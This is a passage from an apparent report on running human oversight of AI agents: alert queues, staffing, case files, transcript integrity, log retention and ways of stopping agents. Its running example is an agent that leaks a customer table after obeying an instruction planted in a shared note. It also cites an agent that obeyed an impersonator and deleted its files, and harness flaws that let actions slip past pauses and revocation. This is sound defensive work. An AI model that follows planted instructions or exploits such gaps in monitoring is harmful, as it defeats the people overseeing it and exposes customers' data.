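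The wait rises so steeply because a reviewer can't use idle time to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet. If no alerts arrive between two and three o'clock and nine arrive between three and four, the idle hour doesn't help clear them. The less idle time there is, the longer the reviewer takes to clear the backlog from a busy hour. Even at three arrivals an hour, with the reviewer idle half the time, about 30% of alerts wait more than ten minutes.

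The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer takes alerts in order of arrival and never rests, that every alert stays in the queue until it is reviewed, and that the queue has been running long enough for the averages to settle.

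Real alerts often break the assumption of independence. A faulty update can make every agent that uses it misbehave in the same minute. If forty alerts arrive together, one reviewer needs six hours and forty minutes to clear them, and a true alert at the back of the queue waits six and a half hours. Smaller bursts also lengthen the wait. If the gaps between arrivals have five times the variance that the model assumes, the wait at five arrivals an hour triples to about two and a half hours, according to Kingman's approximation, a standard formula for irregular queues. The 50-minute estimate is therefore probably too low for agents that share software.

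A team answers alerts much sooner than a single reviewer. When eight people who each clear six alerts an hour are all busy, one of them becomes free about every 75 seconds. Besanson gives the formula for a queue with several reviewers, which otherwise rests on the same assumptions. The table applies it to the company with a million runs a day, whose 1,008 daily alerts arrive at an average of 42 an hour.

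| Reviewers on duty at all hours | Eight-hour shifts a day | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |
| 8 | 24 | 88% | 6.4 minutes | 23% |
| 9 | 27 | 78% | 1.9 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 30 | 70% | 0.7 minutes | 1% |

The company's backlog would grow with 21 shifts a day, the apparent minimum. With 24 shifts, the mean wait would be about six minutes, and with 27 it would be two. A full-time employee works about five days in seven, so covering 27 shifts a day takes about 38 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

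The row for eight reviewers also shows a weakness in Besanson's comparison of the reversibility window with the expected wait. The mean wait of 6.4 minutes is within a ten-minute window, but almost a quarter of alerts miss that window. Companies should set staffing by the share of late alerts they can accept.

### What a long run of false alerts does to reviewers

The calculations so far assume that reviewers judge the last alert of a shift as well as the first. In the example, one alert in 126 is true, so a reviewer who handles 48 in a shift sees a true one about every two and a half shifts. That probably affects how carefully reviewers read. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop taking alerts seriously after seeing mostly false ones.

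Most of the evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch company networks for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Senior staff at the organisations chose whom to ask, so the sample was not random.

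The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent reported a matching rate of one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 in 200. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these "false positives" were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects something the organisation has decided to allow. For example, a tool may keep reporting an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly uses.

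Even if an engineer ordered the 02:10 export, the monitor correctly detected that an agent was sending customer records to an unfamiliar address, so a more accurate classifier would raise the same alert. The company could prevent the alert by giving the monitor a list of approved transfers, which is much easier than improving the classifier.

The interviews show that analysts find false alerts tedious and frustrating, but not how many real attacks they miss as a result. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of SOC professionals experience burnout, but this doesn't measure missed attacks either. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss an earlier study of SOC staff, which found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem.

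A more recent field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a real security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The earlier chain of probabilities assumed 0.9 for correct judgement, and replacing that with 0.83 lowers the share of harmful events that the queue stops in time from 28% to 26%. Twelve people at one SOC are too few for a firm number, and analysts who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than at the end of a night shift.

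The only evidence so far on people who review agents comes from a simulation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The model uses 125 agent actions that Turan labelled by hand. When the reviewer's reliability started to fall after 25 reviews, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of them then ran without review.

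Turan says that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and knows of no measured fatigue curve for this kind of work. Two thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 in the example above, so a company can't use the 64% figure to decide how much to review. The general point is still plausible and has some experimental support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people improved the true-positive rate by about 15% over sending them everything, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

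### Grouping and ranking alerts

The least risky way to reduce reviewers' workload is to group alerts that have the same cause. If a faulty update triggers forty alerts, one reviewer can investigate the update once. But if an agent leaks data around the same time, its alert may be added to a group that a reviewer has already judged harmless. Grouping software should therefore keep apart any alert that involves a different action or destination.

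Ranking keeps every alert but changes the order in which they are reviewed. Suppose the single reviewer with five arrivals an hour takes critical alerts first, and one alert in ten is critical. The mean wait for critical alerts falls from 50 minutes to about nine, while the wait for the others rises only to about 55. Most of those nine minutes are spent waiting for the reviewer to finish the current alert. If the reviewer sets that alert aside as soon as a critical one arrives, the mean wait for critical alerts is under a minute. For a small company that cannot afford a second reviewer, ranking is probably the best remedy, as long as the severity rating is right. A true alert with a low rating waits longer than it would without ranking.

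Severity labels alone are a rather weak guide for ranking alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets, one from a real company's network and the others from test networks. In the company's network, a single tool raised 15,060 alerts during a week that included a simulated attack. Besides severity, their software used the number of alerts the same machine or user had recently triggered, how many different kinds there were, how rare each kind was, and whether it recurred at regular intervals, as alerts from routine automated jobs tend to do.

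They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Random ranking scores 0.5. Severity alone averaged 0.72, and a weighted combination of all five signals averaged 0.92. With 1,000 false alerts in the queue, an average true alert would therefore have about 280 of them ahead of it if the company ranked by severity, and about 80 if it used the combined method. At ten minutes each, those 80 would take one reviewer more than 13 hours, so ranking works best when the queue is short.

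The approach needs no training data and should be easy to adapt to agents. An agent that fails a login, creates a new access key and starts a large upload within an hour is worth reviewing, even if each event is unremarkable on its own. But an agent might do serious harm in a single ordinary-looking step, and the methods that count alerts would then rank it low.

Companies also cut alerts by writing exceptions for activity they consider harmless. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection-rule repositories, such exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception for a supplier's address could easily remain after the supplier's contract ends, so each exception should have an owner and an expiry date.

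### A 43-fold reduction

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) report that fixed severity rules cut the number of findings sent to analysts by a factor of 43. They ran an early-stage agent system 220 times on 120 sets of invented financial documents of the kind auditors check, and their monitors produced 10,453 findings. The rules sent the 243 findings rated "critical" to people and left the 10,210 rated "marginal" to automated tracking. No one had to judge the severity of individual findings.

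Most of the reduction came from a single fault. The agent system read every document as if it were an invoice, and one monitor reported this about 46 times in every run, 10,057 times in all. Grouping the findings by cause would have reduced them about as much. Of the 243 findings for people, 220 came from hidden files that the test software had counted by mistake. Without those, people would have had 23 findings, and the reduction would have been 445-fold. The ratio is a poor measure of triage quality, since software that discarded every finding would score even higher.

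The experiment doesn't show how much harm the rules would miss. Boston and colleagues planted errors in 100 of the document sets and compared those runs with runs on clean versions of the same documents. The monitors' findings looked the same in both, because the system's own faults hid any sign of the planted errors. The rules therefore never had to separate findings about real errors from noise. To measure what triage misses, researchers would need harmful events that the monitors do flag, and a count of how many reach a person. Boston and colleagues present the result mainly as a way to diagnose immature systems, and it seems sound for that purpose, but it doesn't show that a company can safely ignore 97% of its alerts.

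### Letting an AI model review alerts first

An AI model can read each alert before a person does. OpenAI's monitor assigns a category and a severity level, then sends suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief Australia. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which runs a check that uses little compute on all traffic and reserves more intensive analysis for the small share that looks risky. This cut the extra compute its classifiers use from 23% to about 1%.

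The possible savings in human time are just as large. If an AI reviewer closes 90% of the 1,000 false alerts in the example and wrongly closes 5% of the true ones, people receive about 108 alerts a day, which take 18 hours to review instead of 168. Combined recall falls from 80% to 76%, which most companies would probably accept. But if the AI reviewer wrongly closes a quarter of the true alerts, people receive 106 alerts and recall falls to 60%. The queue is almost the same size in both cases, so the company has to test the AI reviewer on alerts it already knows to be true or false.

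AI assistance can also slow a queue down. In the model in *Queue &amp; AI* (2026), AI reduces the average human time per task but increases the average wait. One possible cause is greater variation in review times. Suppose AI summaries let the reviewer clear nine out of ten alerts in two minutes each, but the tenth takes 70 minutes because its summary was misleading. The average review falls from 10 minutes to 8.8, but at five arrivals an hour the mean wait rises from 50 minutes to 77, because a few long reviews delay all the alerts behind them. *Queue &amp; AI* concludes that AI can rescue an overloaded workflow only if it reduces the total human attention the work requires, including time spent checking and correcting the AI's output. A company could test this by timing reviews with and without the summaries, and by handing long cases to a separate person.

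### Load limits and automatic pauses

Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of interacting agents can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. A company can guard against this by setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When alerts exceed it, the company adds reviewers, slows its agents or pauses those with the least important work. In the queueing calculation, pausing enough agents to cut arrivals by 12%, from 5.7 alerts an hour to five, reduces the mean wait from 3.2 hours to 50 minutes. The limit is hard to choose because nobody has measured how many agent alerts a person can review well in a shift. A company could start somewhat below the number its reviewers consider comfortable and check whether their error rate changes with the load.

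The company needs to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers an alert by its deadline. In Besanson's example, an agent places purchase orders, and any order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager's decision. If none arrives, the software refuses the order. Besanson argues that letting actions through when no reviewer is free would switch off the control whenever the queue was overloaded. When review happens after the action, the equivalent is the automatic suspension at the end of the escalation ladder.

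Most pauses interrupt harmless work. With eight reviewers on duty and a ten-minute limit on waiting, the company in the example would pause about 236 runs a day, of which about two would be harmful. With nine reviewers it would pause about 53, and with ten about 11. The daily number of pauses is therefore a useful measure of whether the company has enough reviewers. If it rises, managers will be tempted to extend the limit to half an hour, which would prevent most of the pauses but would also let a twenty-minute export finish before the software paused it.

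## What must a reviewer be able to see, and what evidence must be kept?

A reviewer who opens an alert in time can still make the wrong decision if evidence is missing. The deputy who cut off the agent at 02:18 didn't know whether anyone had approved the transfer, and somebody has to find out before the company can restart the export, warn its customers or close the alert.

### The case file

A case file is the set of records a reviewer uses to decide an alert. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, the results, and its reasoning. SC Media, a security news site, also calls for records of who gave the agent its authority, its configuration at the time, and where its output went. The reviewer also needs the monitor's reason for raising the alert.

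| Item | Question it answers | In the 02:10 case |
|---|---|---|
| Task and who set it | What was the agent supposed to do, and for whom? | A nightly job to tidy old tables, set up by a data engineer |
| Instructions and retrieved material | What did the agent read that could have led to this? | Its standing instructions, and a migration note from a shared folder |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent do, and what came back? | An export command, with the table, the address and the number of rows sent |
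| Identity and permissions | Which account did it use, and who allowed the action? | A database account that can read every table, and any approved export request |
| Subagents | Did it hand work to other agents? | None on record |
| Model and configuration versions | What exactly was running, and what had changed? | A change the previous afternoon that let the agent reach outside addresses |
| Monitor's reason | Why did the monitor raise the alert? | A bulk transfer of personal data to an unfamiliar address |
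| State of affected systems | What has changed, and is it still changing? | 40% of the customer table sent, and the transfer stopped at 02:18 |

A log of tool calls is of little use without their parameters. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. With a log that met only this minimum, the deputy might see that an export had started but not the address, which was the main reason for suspicion.

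Containment can depend on the entry for subagents. If the maintenance agent had passed the export to a subagent with its own credentials, revoking the maintenance agent's credentials would have left the export running. SC Media suggests testing whether the company can trace any credential an agent is using back to a human within two minutes. In the 02:10 case, even a company that passed this test would lose a tenth of the customer table during those two minutes, so the software should attach the chain of delegation to the alert.

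The deputy has no time to read all eight items, so the first screen should show what the agent is doing, where the data is going, whether the transfer is still running and whether an approval exists. The analyst who takes over at six can read the rest.

### How one document changes the verdict

By six in the morning, the reviewer can tell from the file most of what happened. The agent found the migration note in the shared folder and followed its instruction to copy the customer table to the outside address. The note explains the export but doesn't justify it, because an attacker could have put it there. If the company allows exports of customer data only when a manager has approved a request naming the table and the destination, the reviewer must check the approvals system for that request to decide whether the export was authorized.

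| What the approvals system shows | Finding | What the day analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| A current request for this table and this address | The export followed the policy | Arranges for the export to restart |
| A current request for a different table | The export broke the policy | Treats it as a leak, and asks whether the requester made a mistake |
| No request, in a complete record | The export broke the policy | Treats it as a leak, and investigates who wrote the note |
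| No request, but the system has lost that week's records | Undecided | Keeps the agent's access suspended, and asks every manager who could have approved it |

The last two rows may look the same on the analyst's screen, since a search returns nothing in either case. The approvals system therefore needs to report gaps in its own records.

Zhao makes this distinction in an invented teaching case about an agent that emails documents for a firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment in advance through a separate authorisation server. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the server's complete log contained no approval, so the email broke the policy. Another email also had no approval on record, but the firm had lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao calls that case undecidable because the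 approval may have existed.

The chat confirmation fails as proof of approval because it shows only that the agent's software recorded a click or reply under the user's account. If an engineer had typed "yes, go ahead" to the maintenance agent at 02:05, the analyst would have good reason to call the engineer, but no proof that the export was approved.

Approvals should also expire. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable rulebook for agents in which every exception states who approved it, why, and how long it is valid. Without an end date, a request from last year's migration might appear to cover this export. Even a valid request doesn't prove that the export is harmless. The manager may have approved the request after a convincing email from somebody posing as the supplier, and no log records what the manager understood.

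### Why the agent's own transcript is not enough

The software that runs the agent, known as a harness, produces the transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. An AI model made those judgements from the source code, and a model from another company also found none.

Transcripts can be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and leaves both the reply and the rejection out of the saved transcript. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had rejected and omitted replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or for one other. Across all five harnesses they tested,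 only 33 of 365 unaltered transcripts would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but a reader can't identify the misleading ones from the transcripts alone.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This protects a record after the harness has written it, but doesn't ensure that the record was accurate to begin with. Dai and colleagues made one harness omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed its check in all 28.

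Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a transcript has been altered, either. Dai and colleagues gave AI and human readers 115 transcripts with one alteration each, along with the 115 originals. Two AI models each flagged 49% of the altered transcripts, but one also wrongly flagged 5% of the originals and the other 20%. A third model flagged 85% of the altered transcripts, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered transcripts and 10% of the originals.

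Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness, then compared the two logs using rules they had fixed in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts. The researchers had planted the alterations, and their second log captured every message to and from the model, so a company with less complete logs should expect a lower detection rate. Only giving the AI readers the second log barely changed how often they identified the fault the agent had worked on, so software should probably do the comparison.

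For the 02:10 export, the company can check the transcript against the database's audit log, the outgoing network gateway's log and the approvals system, as long as the agent can't write to any of them. It should look for events missing from either side. If the gateway log shows two transfers and the transcript shows one, the transcript is missing a transfer, and the company may have a second recipient to contact. If the transcript shows a transfer that the gateway log has no record of, the transfer may have failed, the transcript may be false, or the data may have left by another route.

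Zhao gives a short proof that the second log is necessary. Suppose the agent's harness writes every record that the analyst can read. One night has a single approved export, and another has one approved and one unapproved export. If the harness omits the unapproved export, both nights can produce the same transcript. No reliable rule can give different verdicts on identical records, so the analyst can't confirm that every export had approval. Signing the transcript doesn't help, because the incomplete transcript also carries a valid signature. The proof assumes that the independent log is accurate and that the agent's team can't alter it, and a company would have to check both.

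A violation is therefore easier to prove than compliance. The analyst can show that the agent broke the policy with one export in the gateway log and a complete approvals record that contains no matching request. To show that nothing else left the database that night, the analyst needs logs that cover every route out.

Shared accounts weaken even an independent log. In another part of Zhao's teaching case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. Because people may also have used the account, the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth. Giving each agent its own account removes that doubt.

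### What reasoning text can prove

Some models produce text describing their reasoning, which METR found can help monitors catch misbehaviour, but this text may not show why the agent acted. SC Media says that most production systems don't expose the model's internal reasoning, and that nobody has verified whether some platforms' reasoning summaries match the underlying computation. It recommends instead keeping a "decision trace", which records what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what came back.

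*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to provide more detail, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. A company can log these details where its platform provides them, but the case file should be enough to support a decision without them.

Suppose the maintenance agent wrote, "The migration note authorises this export." This tells the analyst to look at the note, but it isn't evidence that the note was genuine or that it caused the export. An innocent explanation from the agent should never be enough to close an alert, since a confused or deceptive agent could write the same words. If the agent wrote that it should avoid the monitor's attention, the alert should still go to the safety team, because ignoring a true statement of that kind would do far more harm than checking a false one.

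### Summaries and full records

Agents can call other software hundreds of times within seconds, and SC Media considers it impractical to reconstruct activity at that speed by hand. A deputy with ten minutes to decide needs a summary, and an AI model can write one almost at once.

If summaries cut each review from ten minutes to four, the company with a million runs a day would need about 67 hours of review a day instead of 168, which saves more than twelve shifts. But if the summaries leave out the decisive fact in one true alert out of eight, the probability of correct judgement in the earlier chain falls from 0.9 to 0.79, and the share of harmful events stopped in time falls from 28% to 25%. To make up for this, the company would have to use the saved time to raise the probability of timely review from 0.6 to about 0.69. That seems achievable for a company with a backlog, but one that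 already reviews nearly every alert on time would probably lose more than it gained.

The omissions are hard to notice because the summary still reads well. For example, "The agent sent the customer table to the new supplier" presents an unfamiliar address as a confirmed supplier. A summary may also leave out the previous afternoon's configuration change because it happened before the run began. If an attacker hid an instruction in the migration note, the model writing the summary also reads that instruction and may follow it.

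The AI readers that Dai and colleagues tested give some idea of the likely errors, although they answered questions and cited evidence rather than writing summaries. They identified the fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. However, between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted did not exist in the material. They also overstated the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

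To guard against some of this, a company should have software copy the address, account, row count and approval status directly from the independent logs, so that the AI model writes only the narrative. Each sentence of the narrative should link to a log entry, and software can check that any quoted words appear there. A reviewer can suspend an agent based on a summary, but should open the underlying records before closing a critical or high-severity alert as harmless. Somebody will usually complain soon after a mistaken suspension, but a mistaken closure may never be discovered.

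### Capturing evidence before containment

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence, because its working memory, open sessions and unfinished operations may exist only while it runs. These could show whether a hidden instruction caused the export. The automated sequence in Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, therefore saves a snapshot of the agent's state first, then revokes the agent's credentials, and then notifies the systems that depend on it.

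This order works if the snapshot is quick or the harm is slow. A ten-second snapshot at 02:18 would expose less than 1% of the customer table, which is probably acceptable for learning what caused the leak. A two-minute snapshot would expose another 10%, and those customers would reasonably object that the company had knowingly let their records leak in order to study the agent. For the agent that misfiles invoices, even an hour's delay would hardly matter.

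The deputy should not wait if the harm is serious, still growing and hard to undo, unless the capture takes only seconds. The deputy also should not wait if the agent may be deleting logs, because the delay could destroy evidence too. The deputy can often choose a form of containment that preserves most of the evidence. Revoking the database credentials stops the export but leaves the agent's memory intact for a snapshot immediately afterwards, whereas deleting the machine it runs on would erase everything on it.

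A company can make this choice much easier by copying logs to separate storage as the agent works, which leaves only the agent's memory to capture. It should also set the order for each severity level in advance, since a deputy at 02:15 has little time to weigh preserving evidence against protecting customers.

### Storage and clocks

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over an agent with write access to its log could erase the evidence. Append-only storage prevents this by allowing new entries but no changes to old ones.

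A hash chain adds some protection, but anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and calculate a new chain. The company can make such rewriting detectable by regularly giving the latest hash to another party, such as its auditor. If someone later changed the earlier entries, the new chain would not match the hash that party holds.

Clocks need to agree because a reviewer's conclusion can depend on the order of events. For one email in Zhao's case, the authorisation server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, the agent recorded sending the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway recorded its delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been five seconds fast, the approval would have appeared to come after the delivery, and a properly approved email would have looked like a violation. Companies can synchronise their machines to a common time source and record how far each clock drifts. They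 can also put a shared reference number on every entry about the same action, so that software can match entries without relying on the time.

### How long to keep the logs

The EU AI Act sets minimum record-keeping requirements for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor AESIA (2025), requires providers to keep those logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, "of at least six months". Article 26(6), as published by the European Commission, places the same duty on deployers.

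Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override them. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents those rules require. The EU's 2026 amendment delays these duties but doesn't change the wording of the three articles.

The maintenance agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the company may be free to choose its own retention period. Complying with the AI Act would not guarantee a usable case file because, as Zhao notes, Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The condition about control also causes problems when a company rents its agent, since the vendor may hold the transcript while the customer holds the database log. Their contract should let each obtain the records it needs from the other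 for at least as long as either might investigate.

Companies should keep logs at least until the next review of the queue. The software that checks Mavračić's rulebooks rejects any that set a retention period shorter than the interval between reviews. A company that examines its closed alerts every 90 days but deletes logs after 30 can no longer check two thirds of them. Some leaks are discovered only when stolen data appears elsewhere, which is a reason to keep files on serious alerts longer than raw logs. AESIA adds that companies must not destroy records involved in legal proceedings until somebody authorises it, so they need a way to suspend automatic deletion.

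Storage cost is a good reason to limit snapshots but a weak reason to delete text logs early. Suppose each of the million daily runs produces one megabyte of text, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Six months of logs then take up about 183 terabytes and cost roughly $3,700 a month, which is less than a reviewer's salary in many countries. Keeping a five-gigabyte snapshot of each of the 1,008 daily alerts for six months would cost about $18,000 a month. If the company deleted the snapshots from false alerts after 30 days, that would fall to just over $3,000 a month.

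### Who may read the file

A full record of the 02:10 run might contain the customer table, because tool results can include the rows the agent read. The log would then be another copy of the data the company is trying to protect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a complete log as a high-value target for this reason, and suggests encrypting sensitive fields, allowing access only for particular purposes and managing how long the data is kept.

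The company could also record less, logging the table's name, the number of rows and a fingerprint of the exported file, but not the rows themselves. Zhao recommends that an independent log keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict. But nobody knows in advance what an unusual case will require. A filter that removes free text to protect customers might also remove the hidden instruction that caused the leak. A reasonable compromise is to keep full, encrypted records for a few weeks and a reduced version after that, although a company with a high-risk system would have to check that the reduced version still meets the six-month duty.

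Reviewers can do most of their work with customers' names and details masked, as long as the destination address, the account and the approval status stay visible. When masked details might change the decision, the deputy needs to see them at once, because a quarter of the customer table would be lost during a five-minute wait for permission. The system can allow emergency access without prior approval and record it, and somebody else can check the reason the next day. AESIA recommends logging who opened a record, with what level of permission, from where and when.

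Some files are too sensitive for the ordinary night shift to read, such as those of an agent that works for the company's lawyers or on an unannounced merger. If only two cleared reviewers can read them, alerts that arrive while both are asleep will wait until morning. The company can put a cleared person on the night rota, or let the ordinary deputy suspend the agent without reading the file. The second option costs less but will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

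## How is an agent stopped, and what can be undone?

The deputy ended the 02:10 export by revoking the agent's database credentials. The deputy could have taken the milder step of requiring approval for the agent's next export, or the more drastic step of withdrawing the AI model from every agent that uses it. Each option leaves something running, and most interrupt work that somebody needs.

### From requiring approval to withdrawing the model

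The table lists the main interventions, roughly from the least disruptive to the most.

| Intervention | What it stops | What may keep running | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval | Chosen kinds of action, until a person agrees | Actions already under way, and kinds that nobody listed | Work that has to wait for a reviewer |
| Reduce tools or data access | Future use of that tool or data | Copies the agent has already made, and other tools that reach the same data | Tasks that need the tool |
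| Pause new actions | The agent's next steps | Commands already sent, and queued jobs | Half-finished work, such as files moved from one folder but not yet deleted from the other |
| Revoke credentials | New requests with those credentials | Open sessions, live tokens derived from the credentials, and jobs another system has accepted | Other software that shares the account |
| Block network access | Traffic over the blocked route | Actions inside the network, and jobs on outside services | Legitimate connections, perhaps including the monitor's own |
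| End the process and its subagents | The programs themselves | Scheduled tasks, jobs on other machines, and credentials that still work | Unsaved work, and services that rely on the agent |
| Withdraw the model version | New requests to that model from any agent | Everything those agents have already set in motion | Every product built on that version |

A more disruptive intervention doesn't necessarily prevent more harm. AWS warns against ending an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions. Requiring approval at 02:18 would not have stopped the export, which had already begun.

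Removing a tool may also leave the agent with another way to do the same thing. An agent that loses its export command may still be able to query the customer table and paste the rows into an email. If the company is concerned about the data, it should remove the agent's access to it.

Revoking one of an agent's credentials may not revoke others that the agent obtained with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for agents, calls for revocation to invalidate every credential along the chain of delegation, including those of subagents, without the agent's cooperation. That requires a system that records which credential was used to obtain each new one.

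Revoking an agent's identity also doesn't remove it permanently. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked identity may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which somebody could later exploit. The deputy doesn't have to resolve this at 02:18. AWS recommends attaching a rule to the agent's account that denies every request, which leaves the account in place for investigators. The company can delete the account after the investigators finish.

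ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from participants in a workshop run by NIST, the US standards institute, that cutting one machine off the network may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. For example, an agent could tell one cloud service to copy a stored file to another, and the file would never cross the company's own network.

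Withdrawing a model version makes sense if several unrelated agents that use it start misbehaving in the same way. It is also the intervention most likely to cause damage itself. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services. AWS suggests building "circuit breakers" into workflows that depend on an agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback when the agent becomes unavailable. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, advises organisations to draw up a decision tree in advance, showing what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

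### Work that outlives the agent

Work that an agent hands to other systems can continue after the agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of a task that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the process exit. A worker program on another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

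Zhu and Wang reproduced this problem in a small test suite that used no real providers. A scheduled action still went ahead after cancellation alone, and even after they withdrew the underlying permission at its source. It failed only when the receiving system also refused anything that relied on the old permission. The tests confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it matters in practice. For the maintenance agent, the database and the network gateway should therefore reject the agent's leftover jobs as well as its new requests.

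Stopping everything the agent touched would be too crude, because a reporting service might be running one job for the maintenance agent and another for the finance department. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, shared work may continue only if it is supported by a current permission that doesn't depend on the one the company has withdrawn.

Stopping an agent can set off new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Engineers often build such triggers for good reasons, such as starting a backup system after a crash. Before stopping the agent, the company has to disable the trigger or, if the service must stay up, have a trusted replacement take over. Lu proposes a shutdown controller that works from a protected record of every task the agent has started, delegated or scheduled. If that record is incomplete, the company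 may have to stop unrelated work as well. Lu is writing about test environments, but agents in ordinary use can leave behind the same kinds of triggers and tasks.

### Enforcement outside the agent

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, and this may well work. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand the order, and one following an attacker's instructions may ignore it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that instructions and training alone cannot reliably enforce the authority to stop an agent. It also describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. On the stranger's instructions, the agent deleted its files, handed over its administrative privileges and shut itself down. A company that relies on an agent to obey therefore has to worry about false orders as well as refusals.

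The harness is a better place for the controls than the model, but it can also fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used agent frameworks. Five can hold an action for approval, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the wait. Suppose the maintenance agent requested approval for the export and, in the same step, emailed a copy of the table. The manager could reject the export, but the email would already have gone. Khan also found actions that took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout.

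When Khan ran real AI models on unmodified frameworks, an action still went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. This rate does not predict everyday use, because on more natural customer-service tasks the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw was present but had no effect.

Khan's remedy is a program outside the framework that allows or blocks every action with an external effect. In Khan's own tests, it blocked every violation on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if every action passes through it. If the maintenance agent can open its own internet connection, the export bypasses the program. Database permissions and network gateways work on the same principle, and most companies already have them.

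### Four questions about reversibility

Once the agent has stopped, the company has to deal with what the agent did. Even common agent actions differ widely in whether anyone can undo their effects, who can do it, how long that remains possible, and what is left afterwards.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who? | Until when? | What remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing code under version control | Yes | An engineer with write access | Indefinitely, but with more difficulty as others build on the change | Whatever the faulty code did while it ran |
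| Paying a supplier | Usually only through a refund | The supplier, or sometimes a bank | Until the money is gone or a claims deadline passes | Fees, and time without the money |
| Deleting a backup | Only if the storage service keeps deleted files or another copy exists | A storage administrator | The end of the retention period | Nothing if the recovery is complete, otherwise a gap in the company's protection |
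| Disclosing a file | No | Nobody, though the recipient can delete copies | Too late once the recipient has it | The recipient's knowledge, and copies that nobody can trace |

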